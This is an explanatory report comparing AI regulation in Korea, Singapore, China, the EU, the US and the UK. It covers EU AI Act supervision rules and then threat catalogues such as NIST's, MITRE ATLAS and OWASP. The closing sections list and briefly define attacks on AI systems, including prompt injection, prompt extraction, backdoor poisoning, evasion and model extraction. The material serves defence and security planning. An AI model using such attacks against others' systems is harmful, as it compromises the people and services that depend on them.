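Korea's parliament passed the Framework Act on AI in December 2024, and an enforcement decree followed in 2026. The decree sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thousand times its threshold for general-purpose models. The largest ESM3 model used about a hundredth of the Korean threshold.

The two laws also classify different things. According to Schwab and colleagues, Korea's definitions apply to systems, not models, and refer to scale, training data, how advanced the technology is and its potential impact, but not to the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Korea has in effect created a category for very powerful AI, whereas the EU created one for versatile AI, with a tier for powerful models inside it. The Korean approach avoids the argument over whether a protein model is "general", but it also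 leaves out the great majority of general-purpose models, which need far less compute than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Korea adds a test of how and where a system is used, and its duties apply to "AI business operators", a term that covers both the developer of a model and a company that deploys it. The bank and its supplier could both be operators, so the term alone does not settle which of them should do what. (Schwab and colleagues relied on AI-assisted translation for Korean texts, since nobody on the team had strong Korean, and had experts resolve doubtful passages.)

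### A new category for each generation

Singapore has added categories more often than the EU. The second edition of its Model AI Governance Framework, from 2020, covers what officials now call traditional AI, mostly systems that classify, predict or recommend. Singapore added a framework for generative AI in 2024 and, in January 2026, one for agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and take actions with some independence.

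The 2020 framework helps a company decide how closely people should supervise an automated decision, given how likely and severe any harm would be. The 2024 framework covers areas such as testing, reporting incidents, labelling generated content and dividing responsibility between developers and the companies that use their models. The 2026 framework focuses on limiting what an agent can access and do, and on keeping named people accountable for it.

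The bank's product could fall under all three frameworks. It is both predictive and generative, so the 2020 and 2024 frameworks apply. If the bank then lets the model request missing documents and release the money, the product also becomes an agent, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

So all three frameworks apply to such a model, each to a different part of what the product does, and officials intended the later ones to build on the earlier. This works because the frameworks are voluntary. Schwab and colleagues describe Singapore as publishing methods without obliging anyone to apply them, so where the frameworks overlap, a company only has to read more and reconcile the advice. If Singapore made them binding, the bank would need to know which one takes precedence where they differ, and the answer could change whenever the bank connected a new tool.

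The EU's AI Act has a category for general-purpose models but none for agents. Meyers and colleagues argue that the rules for models do not fit agents, because an agent is a complete system, and that an agent may move in and out of the Act's high-risk uses from one task to the next. For example, an assistant could book meetings and then sort job applications, which is a high-risk use.

China's rules overlap in a similar way, but they are binding. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and other agencies issued them as each technology became prominent. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, rules on "deep synthesis" (synthetic text, images, audio and video) in January 2023, and rules on generative AI services in August 2023. Each set includes a duty to file information with the authorities.

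The categories overlap even as written, because the 2022 rules count generating and synthesising content among the recommendation techniques they cover. A public chat assistant that writes text, makes images and picks which search results to show could fall into all three categories.

This causes less harm than it could, for two reasons. All three sets of rules require filing only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, so the requirement depends on a service's social reach rather than its technique. The same regulator also runs the filing systems, so companies face repeated paperwork more than conflicting orders. Chinese authorities let companies that build on a model already on file use a simpler registration, an approach that resembles the EU's distinction between a model and the systems built on it.

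### The case for duties on the developer

The best argument for a separate category is that the developer alone makes some decisions. A bank that uses a general-purpose model did not choose the training data, cannot inspect it and probably could not afford to retrain the model. Schwab and colleagues write that a model's dangerous capabilities are set during training, that every product built on the model inherits them, and that they may not be visible in any one product. A parcel company that tests its telephone agent thoroughly will learn whether it misdirects parcels, but the company has no reason to check whether the same model can help someone break into a computer network.

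The new category also removes one source of confusion described in the previous section, because a supervisor no longer has to find one category for both the model m and its use u. The label "general-purpose" applies to the model, while the high-risk categories depend on the use. The bank's credit scorer can be high-risk because of its purpose while the model inside it is general-purpose, and the two sets of duties usually go to different companies.

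Still, developers do not control everything that matters about a model. Meyers and colleagues point to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model may inherit many of the large one's risks while using a fraction of the compute. The Commission treats the small model as part of the original if the same developer made both, but if another company made it, it can fall below the threshold for systemic risk. Companies that fine-tune a model with less than a third of the compute used to train it also take on no model-level duties, even if their changes weaken its safeguards. The rule is reasonable because few small firms could document a model they did not build, but it leaves a gap in oversight.

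Meyers and colleagues suggest counting users as an alternative to measuring compute, since risk grows with the number of people exposed. User numbers are easier to measure and harder to game. But they are known only after release, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training finishes. A user count would also miss a dangerous model with few users, such as a specialised scientific one.

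Another objection to relying on the developer is that many governments cannot regulate it. Most of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied import their models from foreign companies. Of 136 provisions on testing and verification, only six are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in Korea, apply to the company that built the model. The researchers cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that such countries would do better to govern how people deploy AI. That may be the realistic choice for a government with little influence over foreign developers, but it makes deployers such as banks and hospitals responsible for things only the developer can change.

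The EU regulates both models and systems. If a bank builds a credit scorer on another company's model, the bank is responsible for the scorer and the developer is responsible for the model. A chat assistant made by the model's own developer is different, because one company supplies both the model and the product, and people can use the product for almost anything.

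## Which authority supervises a product built on a general-purpose model

The developer of the chat assistant supplies both a model and a system, so the AI Act gives it duties for each. The European Commission enforces the duties on models through its AI Office. For systems, EU legislators first relied mostly on national market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products and can order companies to correct or withdraw them. In July 2026 legislators moved part of that work to the AI Office, based largely on who made the model inside the product.

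### From purpose to sector to authority

National supervision starts from a system's intended purpose. The purpose places the system in a sector, and the sector has an authority. Article 74 of the Act, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, makes these assignments:

- For high-risk AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and other products with their own EU safety law, the supervisor is the authority that already enforces that law.
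- For high-risk AI that banks and other regulated financial institutions sell or use in direct connection with their financial services, it is the national financial supervisor.
- For high-risk AI used in policing, border control, courts and elections, it is the data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions.
- For AI used by EU institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

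For everything else, each member state chooses an authority. Member states can also depart from the first two assignments if they make sure the authorities coordinate.

In the notation used for the spam filter, the category c(s) is now a sector and the consequence d(c) is an authority, so the choice of authority doesn't depend on technique. The financial supervisor oversees the bank's new credit scorer, and would also oversee its old regression scorecard if that counts as AI. It is a sensible choice for both because it already examines how the bank lends.

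A system can still fall under two sectors. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) compiles what 21 governments wrote about the draft amendment in February. In it, Austria gives the example of a biometric system that watches students for cheating during exams. The system falls under both biometrics and education in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and it might also be a prohibited practice. Different authorities may be responsible for each. But the provider has at least said what the system is for, so the authorities can work out which of them are involved.

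### An assistant with no particular purpose

The provider of a general chat assistant can truthfully state that its purpose is to help with questions and tasks, which does not correspond to any sector. But its users upload photographs of rashes, ask whether they can afford a mortgage and get help with job applications. No sectoral authority has a claim to supervise the assistant if officials go by its stated purpose, whereas the medical device authority, the financial supervisor and several others all do if officials go by how people use it.

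The Act partly addresses this by giving the provider's duties to any company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk. Suppose the bank tells its loan officers to paste applications into the chat assistant and ask for a credit score. The bank then becomes the provider of a high-risk system, which the financial supervisor oversees. This works when a company decides on the new use and writes it down, but if a loan officer does the same thing without being told to, there may be little record for the supervisor to find.

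Austria argued that no system could be both general-purpose and high-risk. Anyone who checks a high-risk product needs a limited, specified purpose to test it against, and a general-purpose system by definition serves many purposes.

Nobody can test a product for every use, but legislators had already assumed that a general-purpose system could also have high-risk uses. Article 75(2) of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose systems that customers can use directly "for at least one purpose that is classified as high-risk". If a national authority has sufficient reason to think such a system breaks the rules, it must evaluate the system together with the AI Office. The provision doesn't say which sector's authority should start the evaluation.

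### The rule in Article 75

The original Article 75 gave the AI Office powers to monitor a system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, but it did not explicitly exclude national authorities. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which also introduced the codes for testing organisations, made the AI Office's competence exclusive and changed what it covers.

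To find the supervisor of a system's provider under the new rule, one can go through these steps:

1. Is the system a very large online platform or search engine, or part of one? If so, the AI Office supervises it. These are services that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because of their size.
2. If it isn't, does the system run on a general-purpose AI model? If not, a national authority supervises it.
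3. Did the same provider develop both the model and the system, or did two providers within the same undertaking? If not, a national authority supervises it.
4. Does one of four exceptions apply? If so, a national authority supervises it.
5. If none applies, the AI Office alone supervises it.

"Undertaking" is the term EU competition law uses for an economic unit, which may consist of several companies. Legislators added it partly out of worry that, if the rule were based only on the legal entity, a developer could choose its supervisor by putting its model in one company and its products in another. Poland raised this worry again in its comments. Czechia and Italy wanted a definition of the word, and Italy suggested "group" as a clearer alternative. Article 75 still uses "undertaking" without defining it.

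A customer organisation that uses a system under its own authority is a deployer under the Act and has its own duties. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. The bank, the hospital and the parcel company therefore answer to national authorities for how they use a product, whoever sold it to them.

The heading of Article 75 also changed, and now refers to "AI systems" instead of "general-purpose AI systems". The credit scorer is not a general-purpose system, because it does one thing, but it runs on a general-purpose model, which is enough for step 2.

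### The four exceptions

All four exceptions apply to systems whose provider also developed the model:

- AI systems related to products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.
- AI systems for critical infrastructure, which is point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses.
- AI systems whose provider is a law enforcement body, a border management body or a financial institution, but only "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)".
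- AI systems for the administration of justice, which is part of point 8 of Annex III.

The list grew as the governments negotiated. The Council of the EU added critical infrastructure in an early compromise draft. In March, the Cypriot presidency extended the list to law enforcement, border management and judicial authorities and to financial institutions, according to the Council's *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026).

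The third exception seems to contain a drafting mistake. It requires a system to fall "under Article 74(6)", which assigns financial institutions to financial supervisors. Police and border guards come under Article 74(8), so, read literally, the exception would protect only the banks on its list. The presidency's note leaves little doubt that the governments meant to cover everyone listed. Austria had proposed wording that referred to Article 74(8), which would have avoided the problem for the police and border authorities.

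The exception also depends on who provides the system. A bank that trains its own general-purpose model and builds a credit scorer on it remains under the financial supervisor. The exception does not cover an AI developer that sells the bank an identical scorer, because the developer is not a financial institution.

The platform rule in step 1 has no exceptions. If an AI system that compares loans is part of a designated online marketplace, the AI Office supervises its provider, even though a national authority might supervise a loan comparison tool elsewhere. The European Parliament and Council of the EU justify this by the reach of such platforms and the Commission's existing role in policing them. They also want officials to begin with the risk assessments and audits that platforms already carry out under the Digital Services Act.

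### When the rule applies

The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 75 has no starting date of its own, so the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 applies. The duties that the supervisors enforce start at different times:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans on particular AI practices |
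| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general rules, including Article 75 |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material; older generative systems must also mark their output as AI-generated |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices |

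So the supervisors have their powers before most of the rules they will enforce take effect. According to the Council of the EU's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides that Commission officials presented to the governments, no system counts as high-risk until the high-risk rules apply. Article 74's assignment to financial supervisors covers only high-risk systems, so it covers nothing until December 2027. On a literal reading, the exception for financial institutions also covers nothing until then, since it depends on the same paragraph. This matters little while a credit scorer has so few duties, and a court might well read the exception more generously.

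### Four products, two sellers

The four products all run on the same model, so any difference in who supervises them must come from something else. In the first case below, the model's developer builds and sells each product under its own name. In the second, an outside company with no ownership link to the developer builds and sells the same products using the developer's model. Both cases assume that all the high-risk rules apply and that none of the products is part of a designated platform.

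| Product | Seller's supervisor if the model's developer sells it | Seller's supervisor if an outside company sells it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's credit scorer | AI Office | Financial supervisor |
| Hospital X-ray tool | Medical device authority | Medical device authority |
| Parcel telephone agent | AI Office | National authority chosen by the member state |
| General chat assistant | AI Office | National authority chosen by the member state |

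Because the X-ray tool is a medical device, the AI Office does not supervise it, even when the model's developer sells it. Article 74 assigns it to the authority for medical devices whether the seller is that developer or another company.

Which authority supervises a credit scorer built on a general-purpose model depends on who sells it. If the model's developer sells the scorer to a bank, the AI Office checks the developer, because one company provides both the model and the system and that company is not a financial institution. The financial supervisor checks how the bank uses the scorer. If another company sells it, Article 74(6) of the EU AI Act makes the financial supervisor responsible for the scorer, because a bank uses it to provide a financial service. One authority can then check both the seller and the bank.

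The telephone agent poses little risk, and its seller's main duty under the Act is to make sure callers know they are talking to a machine. Even so, its supervisor depends on whether the seller also developed the underlying model, and the same is true of the chat assistant. This rule gives the model developer's own assistant a definite supervisor, which the division by sector could not do. An outside company's assistant still falls to whichever national authority handles products that no sector covers.

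Unless an exception applies, the supervising authority in the table depends on who owns the model and the product. Risk does not explain the differences, because the X-ray tool and the credit scorer are both high-risk and only one of them moves to a different authority. Technique does not explain them either, because all eight cases use the same model.

A change of ownership can therefore change the supervisor without any change to the software. If the model's developer bought the outside company that makes the credit scorer, supervision of the seller would pass from the financial supervisor to the AI Office. Replacing the model can also change the supervisor. If the developer's subsidiary sold the telephone agent and replaced the agent's model with a rival's, the agent would no longer meet the condition in step 3, and a national authority would take over.

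Supervision may also depend on whose name is on the product. The Act counts a company as a system's provider if it has somebody else develop the system and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. If the parcel company ordered its agent from the model's developer and ran it under its own brand, the parcel company would arguably be the agent's provider. The model and the agent would then have different providers, so the national authority would supervise the agent.

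Ownership also determines which authority receives reports of serious incidents. Providers of high-risk systems normally report to the authority of the country where the incident happened. If the AI Office supervises the provider, the provider reports to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a scorer from a provider based in Ireland wrongly rejected thousands of applicants in Portugal, the notice could therefore go to the Irish authority. Portugal asked in February how the new reporting duty would fit with the work of national authorities, especially when an incident affected one country. The final version requires the AI Office to inform only the provider's home authority.

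### Why governments objected

Germany put the main objection most directly, complaining that responsibility would change "based on the model's developer rather than the system's risk" and that oversight would become fragmented. It supported having the AI Office supervise the large platforms, as well as systems from developers whose models pose systemic risk, provided that these systems were not products under Annex I. It also acknowledged that the change might relieve national authorities of some work. But it did not want to displace supervisors who knew their sectors, and said that credit scoring and insurance should stay with financial supervisors.

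Germany wanted to exempt particular uses, which would have kept the developer's credit scorer under the financial supervisor. Legislators instead exempted systems provided by financial institutions, so the AI Office supervises the developer's scorer. Ireland had asked how the draft would treat a credit scorer if the same provider had developed the underlying model. The answer now depends on whether that provider is a financial institution.

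Several governments expected the AI Office's share of supervision to grow. The Netherlands pointed out that smaller organisations were finding it easier to develop general-purpose models, so more systems would meet the condition in step 3. Poland feared that the share would grow because a few large developers would come to dominate the market and also sell most of the products. Estonia questioned why national authorities would not be enough and wanted the AI Office to handle only cross-border cases.

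Other objections concerned AI systems used by the state. Austria argued that whoever supervises AI in policing, asylum and the courts must be independent, and that the AI Office, as part of the Commission, could not be. Commission officials had already said in the Council of the EU slides that the independence requirement governs how member states choose their authorities, and does not apply when the Act itself assigns the task to the AI Office. That is a fair reading of the law, but it does not address the concern about who can look into a country's police files. Legislators responded with the exceptions for public authorities. They also required a national authority to assist the AI Office whenever an investigation involves access to a public authority's data or AI system, much as Poland had proposed.

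The Netherlands also pointed out that if the AI Office has exclusive competence and decides not to pursue a case, a national authority that suspects a violation cannot step in. The final rule lets the national authority send a reasoned request, and the AI Office has four months to say that it will act or explain why it won't. The national authority still cannot take the case itself. It must also send the request through its country's single point of contact. FoxxeLabs' *EU Council Streamlines AI Act with Digital Omnibus While Ireland Accelerates Implementation*, an article on a company website, reported around March 2026 that only eight of the 27 member states had set one up.

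Spain, like some other governments, did not object to the AI Office's exclusive competence, but it was concerned that the Commission would both approve some high-risk systems before sale and supervise them afterwards. The final version requires the Commission to delegate those approvals to independent testing organisations, as the Council of the EU note had proposed. Slovakia welcomed the greater involvement of national authorities but wanted them to be able to raise concerns on their own initiative, which the request procedure allows.

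### The case for one supervisor

The Commission already has exclusive responsibility for general-purpose models. If the model's developer also sells the product, one company holds the information about both, and an official who can demand the model's documentation is well placed to check the product. A fault in the telephone agent may come from the model, the prompt or the connected tools, and the AI Office can ask the same company about all three.

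The Commission also argued that central supervision would need fewer staff. Its officials estimated that the AI Office would need 53 more full-time staff, 15 of whom could come from other Commission posts, while the member states together would need 117 to do the same work. The saving is plausible, because 27 national teams would otherwise each have to learn how the same few models work. But the figures are the Commission's own, predate most of the exceptions that the governments added, and may leave out work that the rule passes back to national authorities. Sweden warned that requests for help from the AI Office could take up a lot of resources and wanted a right to refuse them.

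The Act contains another way to get information about the model to a supervisor. Under Article 75(3), a national authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can send the AI Office a reasoned request, after making all appropriate efforts to get the information itself. The AI Office must then supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The financial supervisor could use this procedure for a credit scorer sold by an outside company, and it would have worked just as well for one sold by the model's developer.

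Whether the exclusive rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks therefore depends on whether knowledge of the model or knowledge of the sector is scarcer. For the chat assistant, understanding the model matters most and no sectoral authority has a better claim, so the AI Office is a good choice. For the credit scorer, most of the hard questions are about lending, namely whether the score predicts default and whether it treats groups of applicants unfairly. A financial supervisor knows how to ask these questions and could get what it needs to know about the model from the AI Office in a month. Legislators accepted this argument for medical devices, and Germany's amendment would have extended it to credit.

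### How Ireland divides the national work

The products that stay with member states still have to go to particular authorities in each country. Ireland's government published a bill for this in February 2026. According to FoxxeLabs, it planned a new central body, the AI Office of Ireland, by August 2026, alongside a distributed model that uses existing sectoral authorities. (The name is unfortunate, since the Irish office and the Commission's AI Office have different jobs.)

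Under this approach, the Central Bank of Ireland would supervise an outside company's credit scorer, and the medical device regulator would supervise the X-ray tool. These regulators know their sectors and already have legal powers over the companies. However, each needs some AI expertise, and somebody has to settle cases such as Austria's exam system. A central office can help with both.

Ireland asked for the AI Office to step in on large platforms only if the authority in the company's home country had not acted on the same violation, which would have been closer to the arrangement in the Digital Services Act. It argued that the draft undermined the country-of-origin principle, under which a company answers mainly to the authorities of the country where it is established. The final version did not adopt Ireland's wording.

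### The United States

Congress has not passed a general AI law that assigns supervisors, so American agencies rely on existing powers. Some of these powers depend on a product's intended use, others on how consumers are treated, and others on whether technology is exported.

For medical products, the main factor is intended use, much as in Europe. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a medical device partly by whether its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. Software that analyses X-rays to help a radiologist reach a diagnosis is a device, so the Food and Drug Administration regulates the hospital tool whoever owns the model. Most general assistants are not devices under this test. If the developer does not offer its assistant for medical use, the assistant does not become a device just because people ask it about their X-rays.

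The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a general power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can act without first assigning a product to a sector. A chat assistant's developer can mislead consumers about safety or privacy whatever the assistant is for. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and had sent such demands to people at other AI companies.

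This approach gives general assistants a supervisor, but only for some problems. The FTC can investigate whether a company broke its promises or treated consumers unfairly, but it has no list of tests that an assistant must pass before release. It also has no power over banks, so banking regulators and the agencies that enforce fair-lending law would supervise the American bank's credit scorer.

The Commerce Department went furthest. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Officials did not need to ask what anyone used the models for. An executive order in June had called for developers to voluntarily give the government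 early access to top models, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare concluded that the government was in practice licensing models anyway.

An order like this affects every product built on the model at once. If a department withdrew the model used in the four products, the bank, the hospital and the parcel company would all have to find another, even though no authority had found fault with what they did. The European AI Office can also restrict a model, but it does so under a law that lists the developer's duties in advance. Export controls were written for another purpose, and developers can less easily predict how officials will use them.

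### The United Kingdom

The British government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, focused on how people use AI and relied on existing regulators instead of creating a general AI regulator. It set out five principles, including safety and fairness, for those regulators to apply within their own fields. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency would deal with the X-ray tool as a medical device, and the Financial Conduct Authority would deal with the lender. Each would be responsible whether the model's developer or an outside company had sold the product.

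Most governments supervise AI more through existing authorities than through a new office like the EU's. Schwab and colleagues found that about four in five of the governance bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had mandates older than general-purpose AI. These bodies can act immediately, but only within their existing powers.

The general assistant is again the hardest case. The Information Commissioner's Office can examine how its developer handles personal data, and the Competition and Markets Authority can act if the developer misleads consumers. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which Parliament wrote mainly for search engines and services where users share content. As passed, the Act covers an assistant that searches the web more clearly than one that only chats. Each regulator therefore supervises part of the assistant, and changing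 one feature can bring in another regulator. These three and the Financial Conduct Authority coordinate through a voluntary forum, which can agree on who should take up a case but cannot give its members new powers.

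## Threat catalogues split between predictive and generative AI

The company that runs an AI product has to protect it from attack, whichever authority supervises the product. Its security team often starts from a threat catalogue, an official or widely used list of the ways people can attack an AI system or the system can fail. For each entry, the team decides whether it could happen to the product, how bad it would be and what to do about it. Shared names for attacks also help companies understand each other's incident reports.

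A threat catalogue is most useful for the attacks a team would not have thought of, so a missing entry does more harm than an unnecessary one. If the catalogue is split into parts, a team that reads the wrong part may never learn what it missed. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a catalogue with one part for predictive AI and another for generative AI.

### How NIST sorts attacks

NIST published the current edition in March 2025 as AI 100-2 E2025. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, cover attacks that exploit the way machine learning works. They leave ordinary break-ins, such as the theft of a server password, to general cybersecurity catalogues. They classify each attack by five properties:

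1. The type of system, predictive or generative.
2. The stage of the system's life, mainly training or deployment.
3. The attacker's goal. It may be to disrupt the service, make it give wrong outputs or extract private information. For generative AI, it may also be misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions.
4. What the attacker can control, such as training data, the model itself or only the questions put to it.
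5. How much the attacker knows about the system.

Misspelling words to get past a spam filter is an attack on a predictive system at the deployment stage. The attacker wants a wrong output, controls only the message and needs to know little about the filter.

The type of system matters more than the other four properties because it divides the report in two, with a separate chapter, diagram and list of attacks for predictive AI and for generative AI. Vassilev and colleagues describe most predictive models as learning only a boundary between classes, as logistic regression does, and generative models as producing content that resembles their training data. They add that people can use generative models for predictive tasks, as the bank does to score loan applications.

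Describing attacks on predictive and generative AI separately makes sense because most industrial uses of AI are still predictive, and some attacks work only on generative systems. A language model receives its developer's instructions and other people's text in one stream, so an outsider's text can act as an instruction. A model that predicts bearing failures has no instructions to override and no dangerous knowledge to reveal. In generative AI, different organisations are also more likely to collect the data, train the model and build the product, which gives attackers more places to interfere.

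The document's history probably contributed too. Two of its co-authors wrote on the blog of their employer, Cisco, that the previous edition concentrated on predictive AI and covered attacks on generative AI only in a preliminary way.

### Two lists with 23 attacks

The 2025 edition opens with a new index, in which each attack has an identifier. By identifier, the predictive list has 15 attacks and the generative list has 13. Five attacks are on both lists, so together they contain

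15 + 13 − 5 = 23 attacks.

| Where the index lists them | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Both lists (5) | Data poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, membership inference, model poisoning through the supply chain |
| Predictive list only (10) | Evasion, black-box evasion, model extraction, reconstruction, property inference, energy-latency, clean-label poisoning, clean-label backdoor, two other forms of model poisoning |
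| Generative list only (8) | Prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, prompt extraction, data extraction, training data attacks, misaligned outputs, leaking information from user interactions, compromising connected resources |

Poisoning is tampering with a model or its training data. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. Evasion alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. Model extraction uses queries to learn about a model's design or weights. Prompt injection overrides a system's instructions, and it is indirect when the injected text comes from a third party, for example in a document the system reads.

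The generative list has 20 lines for 13 attacks because one attack can serve several goals. Prompt injection appears four times. The count may change slightly. Two attacks have identifiers in the body of the report by Vassilev and colleagues but no line in the index, and NIST noted on the report's web page in June 2025 that it will correct an error on the first page of the index.

### The hospital opens the wrong list

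The hospital's X-ray tool runs on a generative model and drafts text, so its security team could reasonably consult only the generative list. The team would miss the ten attacks in the middle row of the table. Ten overstates the loss, though, because most of these attacks have a close relative in the generative half of the report:

| Missing from the generative list | Closest match in the generative half |
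|---|---|
| Two forms of model poisoning | Model poisoning through the supply chain |
| Clean-label poisoning and clean-label backdoor | Data poisoning and backdoor poisoning |
| Reconstruction of training data | Data extraction |
| Model extraction | In the chapter, but not in the index |
| Energy-latency, which slows a model or makes it costly to run | In the chapter, as prompts that set off long tasks, but not in the index |
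| Evasion and black-box evasion | None |
| Property inference, which reveals general facts about the training data | None |

Three attacks have no counterpart. Two of them are forms of evasion, the threat most specific to a tool that reads images. A person may notice nothing wrong with an altered scan, while the model reports a tumour that isn't there or misses a real one. Vassilev and colleagues cite well-known cases from other fields in which altered images made driving software swerve into oncoming lanes or read stop signs as speed limit signs.

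Altered scans and prompt injections need different defences, though an altered scan could arguably count as prompt injection because both are inputs designed to mislead a model. Many defences against prompt injection try to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, which doesn't help with a scan that contains no instructions.

The hospital's team is free to read both halves. The report is voluntary guidance, and Vassilev and colleagues call its contents a starting point. A careful reader would also find model extraction in the generative chapter. However, people increasingly use such lists through software. In the slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) lists building compliance-checking products as one purpose of the index. A product that asked users whether their system was predictive or generative, then loaded the matching list, would omit model extraction for the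 hospital's tool, even though the generative chapter describes it.

NIST could merge its predictive and generative AI lists without renaming anything, because the identifiers don't depend on the split. Data poisoning, for example, has the same number in both lists. A single index of 23 attacks, with a note on the kinds of system each one affects, would contain the same information, and readers would have no reason to skip half of it.

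### What NIST writes about multimodal models and agents

NIST's catalogue does not sort attacks by modality. Vassilev and colleagues state that its predictive taxonomy applies to all kinds of data, and they give examples for images, text, audio, video, tables and cybersecurity data. The catalogue therefore has no separate list of threats for computer vision, which could start or stop applying to a product whenever its inputs changed.

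They discuss multimodal models outside both taxonomies, in the closing chapter on open problems. They conclude from the research that combining several kinds of input does not necessarily make a model harder to fool, even though a written patient history, for example, could reveal that something is wrong with the accompanying scan. An attack on one modality can compromise a multimodal model even when the other inputs are untouched, and researchers have also found efficient ways to attack several modalities at once.

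The standard defence, adversarial training, also takes more resources. Developers add altered examples with the correct answers to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. Vassilev and colleagues warn that the resources needed may become prohibitive as combinations of modalities multiply. A model with k kinds of input has 2ᵏ − 1 combinations that an attacker could alter, which is 7 for text, images and audio and 15 if the model also accepts video. Defending each kind of input separately takes fewer resources, but Vassilev and colleagues consider such defences unlikely to withstand attacks.

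This discussion is mostly about evasion, and it concerns the models whose owners are most likely to consult the generative list. Vassilev and colleagues also say that testing multimodal models against evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, the three main groups in the predictive chapter, is an open challenge. So they recognise that the predictive attacks matter for these models, but the index doesn't reflect this.

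The generative chapter ends with a short section on agents. They are vulnerable to many of the attacks on generative AI, and tools make those attacks more dangerous, because an attacker who takes control of an agent may be able to run code or copy data. In early 2025, research on agent security was still at an early stage. The section refers only to attacks on generative systems, but the parcel company's telephone agent also has to recognise speech, and the research on evading speech recognition is in the predictive chapter.

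### Sorting by the attacker's steps

*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, does not separate predictive from generative AI. It puts attacks into a single matrix organised by tactic, meaning what an attacker is trying to achieve at a given step, such as gaining access to the model. Under each tactic, the matrix lists the techniques that serve it. According to *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the security company Expel, the catalogue had 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 more specific sub-techniques in August 2026.

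ATLAS covers predictive and generative AI in a single catalogue, so a team that uses it cannot consult the wrong half. It includes demonstrations of evasion against malware detectors, which are predictive. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes new exercises that simulate prompt injection against company chatbots. It also reports that a project with sixteen companies, including banks, security firms and Microsoft, contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, with wider coverage of agents and language models. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly. NIST planned to revise its own catalogue every year, but its overlay project, described below, still relied on the 2025 edition in October 2026.

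The matrix is long and does not sort its 101 techniques by product, so the hospital has to work out which ones an attacker could use against an X-ray tool. MITRE has added a filter that separates mature threats from emerging ones, which helps a team decide what to examine first.

### Sorting by what the system can do

OWASP, a community that publishes free guidance on software security, has a list for applications built on large language models (LLMs) and another for agents. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* names the ten entries of the 2026 LLM list:

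1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

The first three are in ranked order. "Excessive agency" means giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. According to OWASP (2026), contributors checked the experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury, whose security company supports the project, says in the announcement that the experts' ranking matched the incident records most clearly on excessive agency.

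The LLM list's scope is defined by technique, so it applies to all four products, which share a model that generates language. None of its ten headings is evasion or model extraction, though a heading can cover more than its name suggests. The hospital's team would therefore get little help with altered scans from this list either.

OWASP (2025) released the list for agents in December 2025. It covers systems that "plan, act, and make decisions across complex workflows", so whether it applies depends on how much a system can do on its own. It applies to the parcel company's agent, which can move a delivery, but not to the X-ray tool, because a radiologist signs every report. If the hospital let the tool order follow-up scans by itself, both the OWASP list and Singapore's framework for agents would apply, even though the underlying model would be the same.

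OWASP's two lists can apply to the same product. The agent's security team uses both, and the LLM list has a mapping to the agent list, to ATLAS and to NIST's work. MITRE has also begun to cover AI in ATT&CK, the general catalogue of attacks on computer systems that it used as the model for ATLAS. ATT&CK sorts attacks by environment (company networks, mobile devices and industrial control systems). MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists new AI-focused techniques for company networks in the October version, so the parcel company's team will find some AI threats in a catalogue it may already use.

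### NIST's overlays bring the split back

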